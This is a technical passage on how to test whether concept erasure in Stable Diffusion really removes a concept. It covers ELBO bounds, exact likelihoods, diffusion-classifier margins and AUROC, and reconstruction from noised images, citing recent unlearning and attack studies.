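The derivation of the ELBO never assumed that the network was well trained. The bound holds for any function that takes a noisy latent and returns a noise estimate, including one that somebody has edited. If the edited model has a high ELBO on a photograph of a church, then its likelihood for that photograph is at least as high. A low ELBO may reflect only a wider gap between the two quantities, the problem that Heng and Soh raised about training on the bound. The gap is itself a divergence:

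$$\log p_\theta(x_0) - \text{ELBO}(x_0) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\bigr)$$

The distribution $q$ describes the paths by which added noise turns the photograph into pure noise. The other distribution describes the paths the model's sampler takes to the photograph, read in reverse. The gap is zero when the two match. An edited sampler might still generate churches often, but by paths that the noising process rarely produces. The ELBO would then be low even though churches remain likely.

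For the comparison with the base model, the inequality gives a ceiling:

$$\text{fall in log-likelihood} \;\le\; \text{fall in ELBO} + \text{gap of the base model}$$

Training on a denoising loss should keep the gap between the base model's ELBO and its log-likelihood fairly small, so if the ELBO hardly falls after erasure, the log-likelihood hasn't fallen much either. This is the strongest conclusion the method offers, and it supports avoidance when the prompt was empty. If the ELBO falls by 295 nats, the log-likelihood may have fallen by 295 or by 20, or may even have risen. Subtracting the fall on other buildings leaves 98 nats as an estimate of the fall specific to churches. The church-specific fall in log-likelihood could be larger or smaller than this, because the gap may have widened by different amounts on the two sets of images.

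There is reason to expect a wider gap after ESD. A normally trained network's predictions at different noise levels are consistent with one another because they all describe the same images under more or less noise. ESD's target adds and subtracts the base model's predictions separately at each noise level. The result at any one level can still point towards the peaks of some distribution, but the distributions at different levels may not be noisier versions of one another.

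ESD also shows how a higher loss can fail to mean more thorough removal. Let $\Delta$ be the shift that the word "church" causes in the base model's prediction. Gandikota and colleagues amplified such shifts tenfold and passed them through the decoder, and found the concept's styles and attributes well represented. For an ideally trained base model and images typical of its output for a prompt, the errors $\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta^*}$ average to zero at every noisy latent, so the rise in loss equals the squared change in the prediction:

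$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta^*}\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert \epsilon_\theta-\epsilon_{\theta^*}\rVert^2$$

An edit that makes "church" equivalent to the empty prompt changes the prediction by $-\Delta$, while ESD with $\eta = 1$ changes it by $-2\Delta$. With the church prompt, the loss should therefore rise four times as much after ESD as after the first edit, although both could leave the unconditional prediction unchanged.

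*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* uses a metric, FADE, that compares an unlearned model with one trained only on the data to keep. FADE approximates the difference in their log-likelihoods by a weighted sum of differences in squared error, computed on the same noised inputs. The paper assumes that the gap is similar in both models and that $L_0$ differs little, on the grounds that the models have the same form and largely the same training data. These assumptions are reasonable if both models have learned to denoise, but much less safe if the last training steps of one used a target like ESD's.

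In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) use unlearned models to estimate which group of training images contributed to a generated picture. They score the picture by the difference in ELBO between the full model and each unlearned one. They acknowledge that the ELBO need not rank models in the same order as the likelihood, though the two correlated strongly in their check on small photographs.

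### Calculating the likelihood itself

A tester who finds a large fall in the ELBO can check it with a slower method that has no variational gap. As the steps of the deterministic DDIM sampler ($\sigma_t = 0$) become smaller, the sampler approaches a differential equation, the probability-flow ODE, which Song and colleagues introduced in 2021. With $y = x_t/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ and $s = \sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t}$, it is simply

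$$\frac{dy}{ds} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$$

The equation runs equally well in both directions. Starting from the latent of a church photograph, a numerical solver follows it up to the heaviest noise and arrives at one particular end point. Along the way the flow stretches or squeezes the space around the latent, and the density has to change to compensate:

$$\log p(y_0) = \log p(y_T) + \int_0^{s_T} \nabla_y\cdot\epsilon_\theta\,ds$$

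The first term on the right is the density of the end point under the distribution of starting noise. The integral adds up the stretching. Without it, the formula would give the density of the noise rather than of the photograph.

The stretching term is a sum of 16,384 derivatives, one for each number in the latent, and calculating them all at every step would be far too slow. The usual shortcut estimates the sum by drawing a random vector $v$, whose entries are each +1 or −1, and calculating $v^\top(\partial\epsilon_\theta/\partial y)\,v$, which equals the sum on average. Each solver step then needs a backward pass through the network as well as the usual forward pass. Murata and colleagues say the method takes too much computation to run repeatedly, so they use the ELBO.

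This method is usually called "exact likelihood", but the random vectors and the solver's finite steps both add error. Using the same vectors for both models removes some of that error. *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2025) applies the method to a narrower problem, removing single training images, and reports the negative log-likelihood of the image to be forgotten. For a concept, a sensible first check would be to score perhaps 20 images of churches and 20 of other buildings this way.

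If the likelihood and the ELBO fall by similar amounts, a looser bound is unlikely to explain the drop in the ELBO. If they fall by different amounts, the result is harder to interpret, because the ELBO bounds the likelihood under the random sampler, while the differential equation gives the likelihood under the deterministic one. The two samplers produce the same distribution if the network is ideal, but an edit can make their distributions differ. The deterministic sampler's likelihood is still useful, since evaluations often use that sampler. A tester can also replace $\epsilon_\theta$ with the guided prediction $\tilde\epsilon$ in the formula to score photographs under the distribution that users sample from at a guidance scale of 7.5.

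### What researchers have measured so far

A short search of preprints found no study that reports the denoising loss or ELBO of erased Stable Diffusion checkpoints on held-out concept images. This is a little surprising, since the test takes little compute and many erasure methods already train on a noise-prediction error. Researchers mostly evaluate erasure by sampling images from the model instead. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes classifying generated images as the common way to measure success. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) likewise generates 100 images for the erased concept and runs a detector on them.

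Methods for making a model forget particular images generally train with the squared noise error. *BEND* (2026) searches a larger family of losses for a replacement. It chooses the loss based on how similar the unlearned model's images are to the memorized image, how good they look and whether they fit the prompt. *BEND* therefore uses a denoising loss only to edit the model and evaluates the result from the generated images.

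Khalafi and colleagues calculate likelihoods with Stable Diffusion v1.4, but they use the base model to score the edited model's images instead of the other way around. In one experiment, they wanted the prompt "cowboy" to still produce cowboys, but without horses. They took pictures from the model being edited and estimated their likelihood under the base model's distribution for "horse", relative to its ordinary output. A low value means the pictures no longer resemble the base model's horses, but it doesn't show how the edited model would score a photograph of a horse. One advantage is that the base model is a properly trained denoiser, so the identity by Kong and colleagues should hold fairly well for it.

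The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is a set of distances between noise predictions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, define three of them for a pair of concept words $c_i$ and $c_j$:

$$d_0 = \lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_T\mid c_i) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_T\mid c_j)\rVert^2$$

$$d_1 = \lVert \epsilon_{\theta}(z_T\mid c_i) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_T\mid c_j)\rVert^2$$

$$d_2 = \lVert \epsilon_{\theta}(z_T\mid c_i) - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_T\mid c_j^{\text{adv}})\rVert^2$$

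All three use $z_T$, the latent at the heaviest noise level. The first measures how differently the base model $\theta^*$ responds to two words. The second compares the edited model $\theta$ with the base model, and the third compares the edited model's responses to a word and to an adversarial prompt, $c_j^{\text{adv}}$.

Li and colleagues used ESD to erase "nudity", then measured two distances for that word and four related ones. The distance $d_1$ grew for "nudity" and "naked" but changed little for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure", while $d_2$ stayed small for all five. They concluded that erasing one word leaves much of the concept in place, and designed a training target that replaces the concept word in ESD's formula with a learned embedding, the adversarial erasure target (AET). They tried it with ESD and with AdvUnlearn, a method that includes adversarial prompts in training. The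 table gives the share of test prompts that produced nudity, first as written and then after the prompt search UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Edited model | Original prompts | After UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20.42% | 76.05% |
| AdvUnlearn | 15.45% | 64.79% |
| ESD with AET | 6.38% | 26.06% |
| AdvUnlearn with AET | 1.41% | 5.63% |

With the new target, $d_2$ was larger for every word. (The paper's text gives a drop of 59.16 points against AdvUnlearn for ESD with AET, but that figure is for AdvUnlearn with AET. The drop for ESD with AET is 38.73 points.) The full method adds a way of protecting other concepts. On churches, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 6% of prompts against the full method, compared with 60% against ESD.

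The attack results are good evidence that the new target makes erasure harder to undo, but the distances are weaker evidence about what the model represents. Because $z_T$ contains almost no image information, the distances mainly measure how the network responds to words. Redirecting "nudity" to something else will raise $d_1$, just as destroying the concept might. The small values of $d_2$ are also puzzling. If an adversarial prompt produces nudity when the plain word does not, the two predictions must differ substantially at some point during sampling, and a single distance at the first step can miss that difference.

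Li and colleagues support $d_1$ with a proposition. Let $\Delta_T$ be the squared distance at $z_T$ between the base model's predictions for the concept and for its replacement. They argue that if training brings the erasure loss down to $\delta < \Delta_T$, the edited prediction has moved from the original by at least $(\sqrt{\Delta_T} - \sqrt{\delta})^2$. This follows if $\delta$ limits the loss at the last noise level, but the proof uses a $\delta$ that limits only the average over all levels. With 1,000 levels, the loss at the last one could be as high as $1{,}000\,\delta$, so the guarantee is much weaker than the proposition claims.

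$d_1$ would become a test on images if the tester replaced $z_T$ with noised latents of church photographs and gave both models the same church prompt. The squared distance would then approximate the rise in denoising loss, by the relation used above for ESD. That relation holds only for images typical of what the base model generates for the prompt. It fails with the empty prompt, because churches are only a small part of what the base model generates without a prompt. In that case, the tester has to measure the loss on the photographs directly.

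## Testing whether the erased model still classifies the concept

The measurements so far compare two networks on the same photograph with the same prompt. A diffusion classifier instead keeps the network fixed and changes the prompt. It measures the denoising loss on a photograph with one prompt per class and picks the class whose prompt gives the lowest loss. If an edited model denoises a photograph of a church better with "a picture of a church" than with "a picture of a parachute", the word "church" still helps the network with that photograph.

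Two papers introduced the method for text-to-image models in March 2023: *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) and *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini, 2023). A zero-shot classifier needs only the names of the classes and no labelled training images.

### From losses to a class

Bayes' rule turns the likelihood of a photograph $x$ under each class prompt $c_i$ into a probability for each class:

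$$p(c_i\mid x) = \frac{p(c_i)\,p(x\mid c_i)}{\sum_j p(c_j)\,p(x\mid c_j)}$$

If all classes are equally common beforehand, the $p(c_i)$ terms cancel. Calculating $\log p(x\mid c_i)$ itself would take too long, so the method puts the ELBO in its place. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues then simplify the ELBO by giving every noise level the same weight, which leaves

$$p(c_i\mid x) \approx \frac{e^{-\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\ell_j}}, \qquad \ell_i = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_i)\rVert^2$$

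In practice, the classifier works as follows.

1. Write one prompt per class from a single template, such as "a picture of a …".
2. Encode the photograph, choose a noise level, draw noise and mix the two.
3. Give the network this noisy latent once with each prompt, and record each squared error.
4. Repeat with other noise levels and other noise, then average the errors for each prompt.
5. Pick the prompt with the lowest average.

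The ranking of the prompts and the differences between their errors are more useful than the probabilities, which are not worth reporting. Each $\ell_i$ is a sum over 16,384 numbers, so a difference of only 0.0005 per number between two prompts gives odds of about 3,600 to 1.

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues found that equal weights improve accuracy in a Diffusion Transformer that takes ImageNet class labels instead of prompts. At a resolution of 256 × 256, the model classified 77.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly with equal weights and 71.6% with the weights of the variational bound. At 512 × 512, the figures were 79.1% and 74.0%. A plausible reason is that the bound gives so much weight to light noise, where most of the error concerns fine texture that many classes share.

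### What it costs

The method would be impractically slow if each prompt were tested with different noise. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues plotted the error for a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog with the correct breed in the prompt and with "Samoyed", a similar-looking breed. The error varied widely between noise draws, but the difference in error between the two prompts varied much less. Clark and Jaini tested Google's image generator Imagen on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and estimated that sharing the noise between classes cut the number of predictions by a factor of about 100.

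Dropping unlikely classes early reduced computation by another factor of 8 to 10. After scoring each remaining class at least 20 times, Clark and Jaini compare it with the current leader in a paired t-test and discard it if the p-value is below 0.002. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues drop classes in fixed stages. For Oxford Pets, which has 37 breeds, they score every breed 25 times, keep the best five and score those another 225 times. Classifying one photograph then takes 18 seconds on an RTX 3090 graphics card. A photograph from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, takes about 1,000 seconds.

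A test of an erased model needs only about ten classes and should skip this pruning. The erased word may well have the highest error and drop out in the first round, but the tester needs to know exactly how much its error exceeds the others'. Without pruning, 50 photographs from each of ten classes, 40 noise levels, eleven prompts (one for each class plus the empty prompt) and two networks require 440,000 predictions. The timing for Oxford Pets implies about 114 predictions per second, so the test would take a little over an hour on the same card.

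### How well unedited models classify

The table gives the accuracies from 2023 for the five datasets that both papers used.

| Dataset | Classes | Stable Diffusion 2.0, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues | Stable Diffusion v1.4, Clark and Jaini |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Oxford Pets | 37 | 87.3% | 72.5% |
| Food-101 | 101 | 77.7% | 71.6% |
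| ImageNet | 1,000 | 61.4% | 61.9% |

For comparison, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues measured 58.2% on ImageNet for a small version of CLIP and 76.8% for a large one. The two columns don't show which classifier is better, because the models and numbers of test images differ. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues also chose between squared and absolute error separately for each dataset. Clark and Jaini describe the other group's results as slightly worse than their own, but in the table that group's results are better on four of the five datasets.

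The base model's failures matter more than its successes to someone testing an edited copy of Stable Diffusion v1.4. With ten classes, chance is 10%, and Clark and Jaini found that the unedited model reached only 12.4% on satellite photographs (EuroSAT), 13.4% on house numbers (SVHN) and 19.1% on handwritten digits (MNIST). If someone erased "river" and then measured 12% on satellite photographs, the edit would explain almost none of that low accuracy. The tester should therefore run the base model first and continue only with classes that it recognises reliably.

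Image size has a large effect too. Clark and Jaini found that shrinking ImageNet photographs before testing reduced accuracy from 61.9% to 34.6% at 64 × 64 pixels and to 15.5% at 32 × 32. They suspect that Stable Diffusion does badly on small images because its developers trained it only on large ones. Photographs of churches for this test should be at least 512 pixels on each side, which rules out many standard datasets. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues found that only 4.5% of ImageNet test images are that large.

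The classifier also relies heavily on shape. Clark and Jaini tested it on images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with elephant skin. Stable Diffusion named the shape in 72.5% of them, compared with 51.6% for CLIP. Relying on shape helps with churches, which have a characteristic outline. An artist's style depends more on texture, so the base model may classify objects well but styles poorly.

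### Noise draws, weights and kinds of image

Later work found that the accuracies above depend a good deal on the details of the procedure. *Noise Matters* (Wang and Chen, 2025) studied the effect of the random noise. With all noise at level 500, it reports an ImageNet accuracy of 17.34% for one noise draw per photograph and 25.94% for the average of five. The first figure is uncertain because the paper prints the same 17.34% for a different dataset in another table, but the main result doesn't depend on it. Wang and Chen trained a fixed noise pattern, together with a small network that adjusts it to each photograph. With 16 labelled examples per class, a single draw of this noise reached 29.13%.

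Trained noise is a bad choice for testing an erased model, because the labelled church photographs used to train the noise could put information about churches into it. The test would then partly measure what the tester had supplied. Random noise at many levels is safer. To check that the results are stable, the tester can repeat the whole test with a second random seed and count the photographs that change class.

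Wang and Chen also found that the best noise depends on what separates the classes. On CIFAR-10, where shape matters most, training shifted the noise towards low frequencies, which correspond to large structures. On a dataset of textures, it shifted the noise towards high frequencies. Testing for churches may therefore require different noise levels than testing for brushwork.

The 2023 papers weight the levels differently. When Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues used a single level on Oxford Pets, accuracy was highest near level 500, but with more predictions, levels spaced evenly over the whole range did better. Clark and Jaini apply the weights $e^{-7t}$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1, to the error in the estimated image rather than in the noise. Under the noise schedule of Stable Diffusion v1, the equivalent weights on the noise error are less than 0.001 at level 1, 0.06 at level 100, 0.08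 at level 500 and 0.2 at level 1,000. Both papers thus give less weight to the lightest noise than the ELBO does.

How much the weights matter depends on the model. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 3 Medium on 33 tasks covering objects, attributes, positions and counting. Version 3 Medium generates complex scenes best but classified less accurately than the earlier versions (39% against 43%). Learning the weights from 5% of each dataset raised 3 Medium's accuracy from 63% to 98% on a task that matches attributes to objects, and from 30% to 42% on a spatial task. Versions 1.5 and 2.0 gained little, which suggests that the choice of weights may not matter much in tests of v1.4.

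Accuracy also depended on which model had generated the images. Jeong and colleagues built a benchmark, Self-Bench, from pictures that the three models generated, and human annotators removed the failures. Each model classified its own pictures well and the other two models' pictures less well. Version 3 Medium's accuracy dropped the most, by up to 38% on pictures of two objects. In some tasks with pictures from version 2.0, its accuracy was zero at more than half of the noise levels.

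An erasure test can check whether recognition depends on the kind of image by using both real photographs and pictures that the base model generated from the prompt "a picture of a church". If the base model classifies both kinds correctly but the edited model classifies only the generated churches correctly, the edit has made recognition depend more on the kind of image. The weights on the noise levels should be chosen using the base model and kept the same for the edited model. Learning new weights for the edited model would instead test whether any combination of noise levels still separates churches from the rest.

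Jeong and colleagues found that models that generated a type of scene more reliably also classified it more accurately in pictures the models had generated themselves, with a correlation of 0.77. However, they tested only unedited models, and an erasure method could easily break this connection. An edited model that still classifies churches may therefore be unable to generate them.

### Ten prompts and one erased word

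The object experiment of Gandikota and colleagues provides ten convenient classes: church, parachute, golf ball, gas pump, chain saw, garbage truck, French horn, cassette player, tench (a fish) and English springer (a dog). Suppose the base model picks "church" for 90% of the church photographs, and the edited model picks it for 10%, the rate of random guessing. The word no longer helps the network, which could have happened in two ways.

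A fall to chance, 10% here, is consistent with both avoidance and destruction. Under avoidance, the edit has redirected the word, and the network may still represent churches as well as before. Destruction can produce the same result if the edit has removed whatever represented steeples and arches, because then no word could improve the prediction. The fall shows that the link between this word and these images is broken, which is the first of the four claims set out earlier, but it does not settle the other three.

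High accuracy doesn't rule out destruction either. In Lu and colleagues' usage, destruction makes churches less likely but leaves the guidance from the prompt intact. By the Bayes identity given earlier, the word's advantage over the empty prompt is $\log p(\text{"church"}\mid x) - \log p(\text{"church"})$. With the guidance intact, the first term stays the same for a photograph of a church. If churches have become rare in the model's output, the second term is more negative than before, so the advantage grows. A model could therefore lose almost all of its probability of producing churches and still classify a photograph of one correctly.

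The classifier could also score close to 90% on churches after an edit that had removed all meaning from the word "church". UCE can replace "church" with the empty prompt, and if that edit succeeds, both prompts give the same loss. On a photograph of a church, the nine other prompts are all wrong, and a wrong prompt usually makes the prediction worse than no prompt, so "church" has the lowest loss.

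After erasure, the prompt "church" may act like an empty prompt and still give the lowest denoising loss on church photographs, because the other nine class prompts fit them badly. Adding the empty prompt as an eleventh candidate exposes this, because "church" will no longer give a lower loss than it. Testing on photographs from outside the ten classes also helps, since an emptied "church" prompt would also give the lowest loss on bridges and waterfalls, which the other nine prompts don't fit either.

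### When the word does worse than chance

ESD should push accuracy below chance, for a reason that its training target makes clear. What follows is a derivation from the idealised target with invented numbers, not a measurement. Let $\epsilon_\varnothing$ be the prediction with the empty prompt and $\epsilon_{\text{church}}$ the base model's prediction with the church prompt, and define

$$r = \epsilon - \epsilon_\varnothing, \qquad d = \epsilon_{\text{church}} - \epsilon_\varnothing$$

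Here $r$ is the error that remains without a prompt, and $d$ is the shift that the word adds. Before erasure, the squared error with the word is

$$\lVert r - d\rVert^2 = \lVert r\rVert^2 - 2\,r\cdot d + \lVert d\rVert^2$$

The word helps if the shift points in the direction of the remaining error, so that $r\cdot d$ is large enough to outweigh the cost $\lVert d\rVert^2$ of moving the prediction at all. ESD's target replaces the shift $d$ with $-\eta d$. If fine-tuning meets the target exactly and leaves the unconditional prediction alone, the error becomes

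$$\lVert r + \eta d\rVert^2 = \lVert r\rVert^2 + 2\eta\,r\cdot d + \eta^2\lVert d\rVert^2$$

The term $\lVert r\rVert^2$ is the error with the empty prompt, so it drops out when we compare the two prompts. We define the margin as the loss with the empty prompt minus the loss with the word, both summed over the latent. A positive margin means that the word lowers the loss. Suppose that $\eta = 1$ and $\mathbb{E}\lVert d\rVert^2 = 4$ on all photographs, while $\mathbb{E}[r\cdot d]$ is 5 on churches and 0 on everything else.

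| Photographs | $\mathbb{E}[r\cdot d]$ | Margin before erasure | Margin after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churches | 5 | 6 | −14 |
| Other subjects | 0 | −4 | −4 |

Before erasure, the word does better than the empty prompt by 6 on churches and worse by 4 on other subjects. After erasure, it does worse by 14 on churches and still by 4 on other subjects. The gap between the two groups is 10 both before and after, so the edited model separates churches from other images as well as the base model did, but with the sign reversed. The reversed shift does the most damage on the images where the original word was most useful.

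In the ten-way test on a photograph of a church, the other nine words would each score about 4 worse than the empty prompt, if they behave like wrong prompts elsewhere. "Church" scores 14 worse and comes last, so accuracy on churches would be close to zero rather than the 10% expected from guessing. Fifty photographs are enough to distinguish the two rates, because if the true rate were 10%, the chance of getting none right would be about 1 in 200.

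A real ESD model may not match the derivation. Training may stop short of the target, so the word's effect could lie anywhere between its original shift and the full reversal. If no shift remained, both margins would be zero and the edited model would look like one that maps "church" to the empty prompt. The average size of $d$ may also differ between churches and other subjects, which would make the gap larger or smaller than 10.

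The edited model may also match its training target less closely on noised photographs of real churches. ESD trains on partly denoised images that the edited model generates from the prompt, and fewer of these show churches as the erasure takes effect. ESD-u often still generates churches, so it probably falls well short of the full reversal for this class.

### Reporting the margin, the AUROC and the synonyms

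Average accuracy alone would hide most of this. Suppose the base model scores 90% on each of the ten classes. If the edit reduces accuracy on churches to chance and leaves the other classes unchanged, the average falls to 82%. If the edit instead reverses the word's effect, so that accuracy on churches falls to zero, the average is 81%. The averages are almost the same, although the first model no longer responds to churches when given the word and the second responds to them strongly. Accuracy on churches should at least be reported separately from accuracy on the other nine classes.

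Comparing the average margin on church photographs with the average margin on other photographs shows the direction and size of the effect. Accuracy leaves out the size, because a photograph counts as correct whether the margin in the word's favor is small or large.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes the comparison in one number without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen church photograph has a higher margin than a randomly chosen photograph of something else. A value of 0.5 means that ranking photographs by margin separates churches from other subjects no better than chance. In the example above, if the margins in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, the AUROC is 0.92 before erasure and 0.08 after it.

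An AUROC of 0.08 would be evidence that the edited network still distinguishes churches, because the word's effect depends on whether the photograph shows one. The photographs of other subjects need to include other buildings, preferably barns, castles and town halls. Otherwise a low AUROC might only mean that the network distinguishes buildings from fish and dogs.

A low AUROC is harder to interpret after gradient ascent, which trains the model to denoise churches badly when the prompt names them. To do worse on churches than on barns, the model must respond to something in the church images. But that might be only a crude cue, such as a pointed shape against the sky, and the model might have lost the rest of the concept. An AUROC near 0.5 with the erased word is also ambiguous, because either removing the word's meaning or removing the concept itself can cause it.

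Synonyms help separate these cases. The tester scores the same photographs with "chapel", "cathedral" and a description that avoids the usual nouns, such as "a stone building with a steeple and a cross". If "cathedral" still gives an AUROC close to the base model's while "church" gives 0.5, the network can still recognise these buildings and the edit has mainly affected one word, which counts as avoidance. This matters in practice because users can type "cathedral" too.

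If classification fails with every synonym, the result is less clear, because an edit to the cross-attention weights changes the output for every text vector that resembles the erased one. Avoidance can therefore extend to many related words. Only the loss with the empty prompt, measured as in the previous section, can then show whether the images have become less likely.

The list of synonyms should be fixed in advance and include only words that work in the base model. Unedited models are not very sensitive to wording. Clark and Jaini tried four prompt templates on CIFAR-100, and the accuracies were all within 1.5% of each other. The templates changed only the words around the class name, so the base model still needs testing on each synonym. If the base model performs similarly with "church" and "cathedral" and the edited model does not, the edit is the likely cause.

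### Diffusion classifiers in erasure research

A brief search of preprints found no study that reports diffusion-classifier accuracy for a set of erased models. The closest, by Lu and colleagues, compares seven erasure methods and the unedited model, but it measures accuracy with separate classifiers that label generated images. One of its tests, classifier guidance, uses a classifier to steer the erased model's sampler towards the concept, rather than using the erased model itself as a classifier.

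*Rethinking the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure and a New Method* (2025) uses a diffusion classifier built from an unedited Stable Diffusion 2.1 to sort the images that erased models generate under attack into 50 classes. The classifier's accuracy on churches therefore depends on what Stable Diffusion 2.1 has learned about them, regardless of what the edited model has retained. Running the same procedure with the edited network in place of Stable Diffusion 2.1 would measure whether the edited model can still classify the concept.

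In *SDErasure* (ICLR 2026), Miao, Fang and colleagues argue that generating each concept depends on a small number of critical noise levels. Their erasure method uses a diffusion classifier to find these levels, and *Not All Steps Matter* (2026) describes the fine-tuning as aimed at them. Training aligns the model's predictions for the concept with those for a replacement, while two further loss terms protect other concepts and the early sampling steps. Miao and colleagues report that the method effectively eliminates the concept and that the Fréchet Inception Distance falls from 9.51 to 6.74, which indicates better image quality.

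Later evidence suggests that models edited this way can still generate many of the erased objects. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) audited six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, including SDErasure. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find features that responded more weakly to the concept after erasure than before. They then added the original model's values for a few dozen of these features back into the edited model as it generated images. For SDErasure, the table gives the share of images in which a detector found the concept when the values were added to these features and when the same values were added to randomly chosen ones.

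| Erased concept | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 81% | 6% |
| Truck | 80% | 5% |
| Fire hydrant | 69% | 3% |
| Bicycle | 81% | 44% |
| Pikachu | 25% | 0% |
| Style of Monet | 0% | 0% |

These results are exploratory, and each row shows the better of two ways of choosing where to intervene. The added values come from the original model, so they carry some information about cats. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the edited model may be building the concept partly from these values, and some outputs had only parts or textures of it. Even random features brought bicycles back in 44% of images, which suggests that the bicycle erasure was fragile.

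A diffusion classifier would test SDErasure without using anything from the original model, but averaging over all noise levels could hide the edit's effect. If the edit changes the predictions mainly at a few critical levels, the word "cat" may keep its usual margin at all the others, and the average could look almost normal. A plot of the margin at each level would show a dip where the training took effect. SDErasure uses a diffusion classifier to choose those levels, so a dip there mostly confirms that the training worked. The margins at the other levels, and those for words such as "kitten", are better evidence of what the edited model has kept.

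## Reconstructing concept images and scoring the noise they come from

A reconstruction test produces an image rather than a number such as a denoising loss or classification margin. The tester takes an image of the erased concept, such as a church, adds noise to it or traces it back to noise, and has the erased model turn the result into an image again. A church in the new image doesn't by itself show that the model still represents churches, because much of the original church may have survived in the noise.

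### Noising a photograph part of the way

In the simpler version, the tester encodes the photograph, adds noise up to an intermediate level $t$, and runs the erased model's sampler from there with the empty prompt. An image classifier then checks the result for a church. In Stable Diffusion v1, the photograph's weight in the mix falls from 0.82 at level 250 to 0.24 at level 750.

The choice of level decides what the test can detect. For a well-trained model, the finished images are samples from what the model considers plausible given the noisy input, and Bayes' rule gives the odds that they show a church:

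$$\frac{P(\text{church}\mid x_t)}{P(\text{other}\mid x_t)} = \frac{P(\text{church})}{P(\text{other})}\times\frac{p(x_t\mid\text{church})}{p(x_t\mid\text{other})}$$

The first factor on the right is how often the model produces churches without a prompt. The second is how strongly the noisy photograph points to a church. An edit that makes churches 1,000 times less likely divides the odds by about 1,000 at every noise level, but the drop is visible only at noise levels where the photograph's evidence is weak enough. The table shows this with invented numbers for a base model that produces one church for every 1,000 other images.

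| Noise level | Evidence for a church in $x_t$ | Churches from the base model | Churches after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | $10^{12}$ to 1 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 500 | $10^{7}$ to 1 | Over 99.9% | 91% |
| 750 | $10^{4}$ to 1 | 91% | 1% |
| 900 | 10 to 1 | 1% | Under 0.1% |

At level 250, even severe destruction doesn't affect the results. The useful levels are those where the base model starts to lose the church. A tester should run both models over the whole range and compare the levels at which half of the images still show churches. Under avoidance, the two levels should be about the same, because the empty prompt doesn't trigger the redirection. Under destruction, the edited model should lose the church at a lower noise level than the base model.

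The formula assumes that the sampler adds fresh noise at each step ($\sigma_t > 0$) and that the network's predictions at different noise levels are consistent with each other. An edit may break that consistency. General damage to the model can also move the curve, so the tester needs to run the same procedure on barns and town halls.

Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Concealment?*, introduced a related test called partial diffusion, which starts from random noise rather than from a photograph. The base model carries out a chosen fraction of the sampling steps with the prompt, and the erased model completes the image with the same prompt. They compare the results with two sets of reference images, one from each model working alone, using two scores:

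- The Concept Retrieval Score measures how similar the latent representations of the erased model are to those of the base model.
- The Concept Confidence Score measures the probability that the erased model's images match what the base model knew.

Their examples show that an erased model may need little help to produce the erased content. After the base model had done 25% of the steps, an ESD-x model trained to erase Van Gogh's style finished "Starry Night by Van Gogh" in that style. Likewise, a model edited with another method, Ablating Concepts, again produced dragons in the style of the illustrator Greg Rutkowski. The erased content did not return with a third method, SDD, which they tested on nudity.

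In the Van Gogh example, the style came back even though ESD's prompt should push the image away from it. But the base model had already shaped the image, and these images alone don't show how much of the style it contributed. A test with a noised photograph has the same problem, though the tester at least knows exactly what the input was.

*No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses partial diffusion as its main evaluation and describes it as bypassing text conditioning altogether. This would be true with an empty prompt, but in the algorithm Sharma and colleagues published, the erased model receives the prompt too.

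With this audit, Deng and colleagues find that models still retain the erased concept even when the erasure method was built to withstand adversarial prompts. They attribute this to how narrow the edits are. The cross-attention key and value weights make up only 2.23% of the denoising network in Stable Diffusion v1.5, so changing them can leave the rest of the network able to reconstruct the concept.

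Their own method, AVCE, also edits the self-attention weights, then fine-tunes both sets of weights with losses based on the audit. They report audit scores 3.84 times better than the strongest competing method and attack success rates 4.92 times lower. Because training used the audit's signal, the better audit scores partly show that the training worked, as with gradient ascent and the denoising loss. The attack results are more independent of the training, but not fully, because AVCE also begins by searching for text embeddings that revive the concept.

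### Tracing an image back to its seed

Full inversion removes the choice of noise level by going all the way to $x_T$, the starting noise or seed. With $\sigma_t = 0$, rearranging the DDIM step gives the noisier latent in terms of the cleaner one:

$$x_t = a_t\,x_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$$

$$a_t = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}},\qquad b_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_t} - a_t\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}$$

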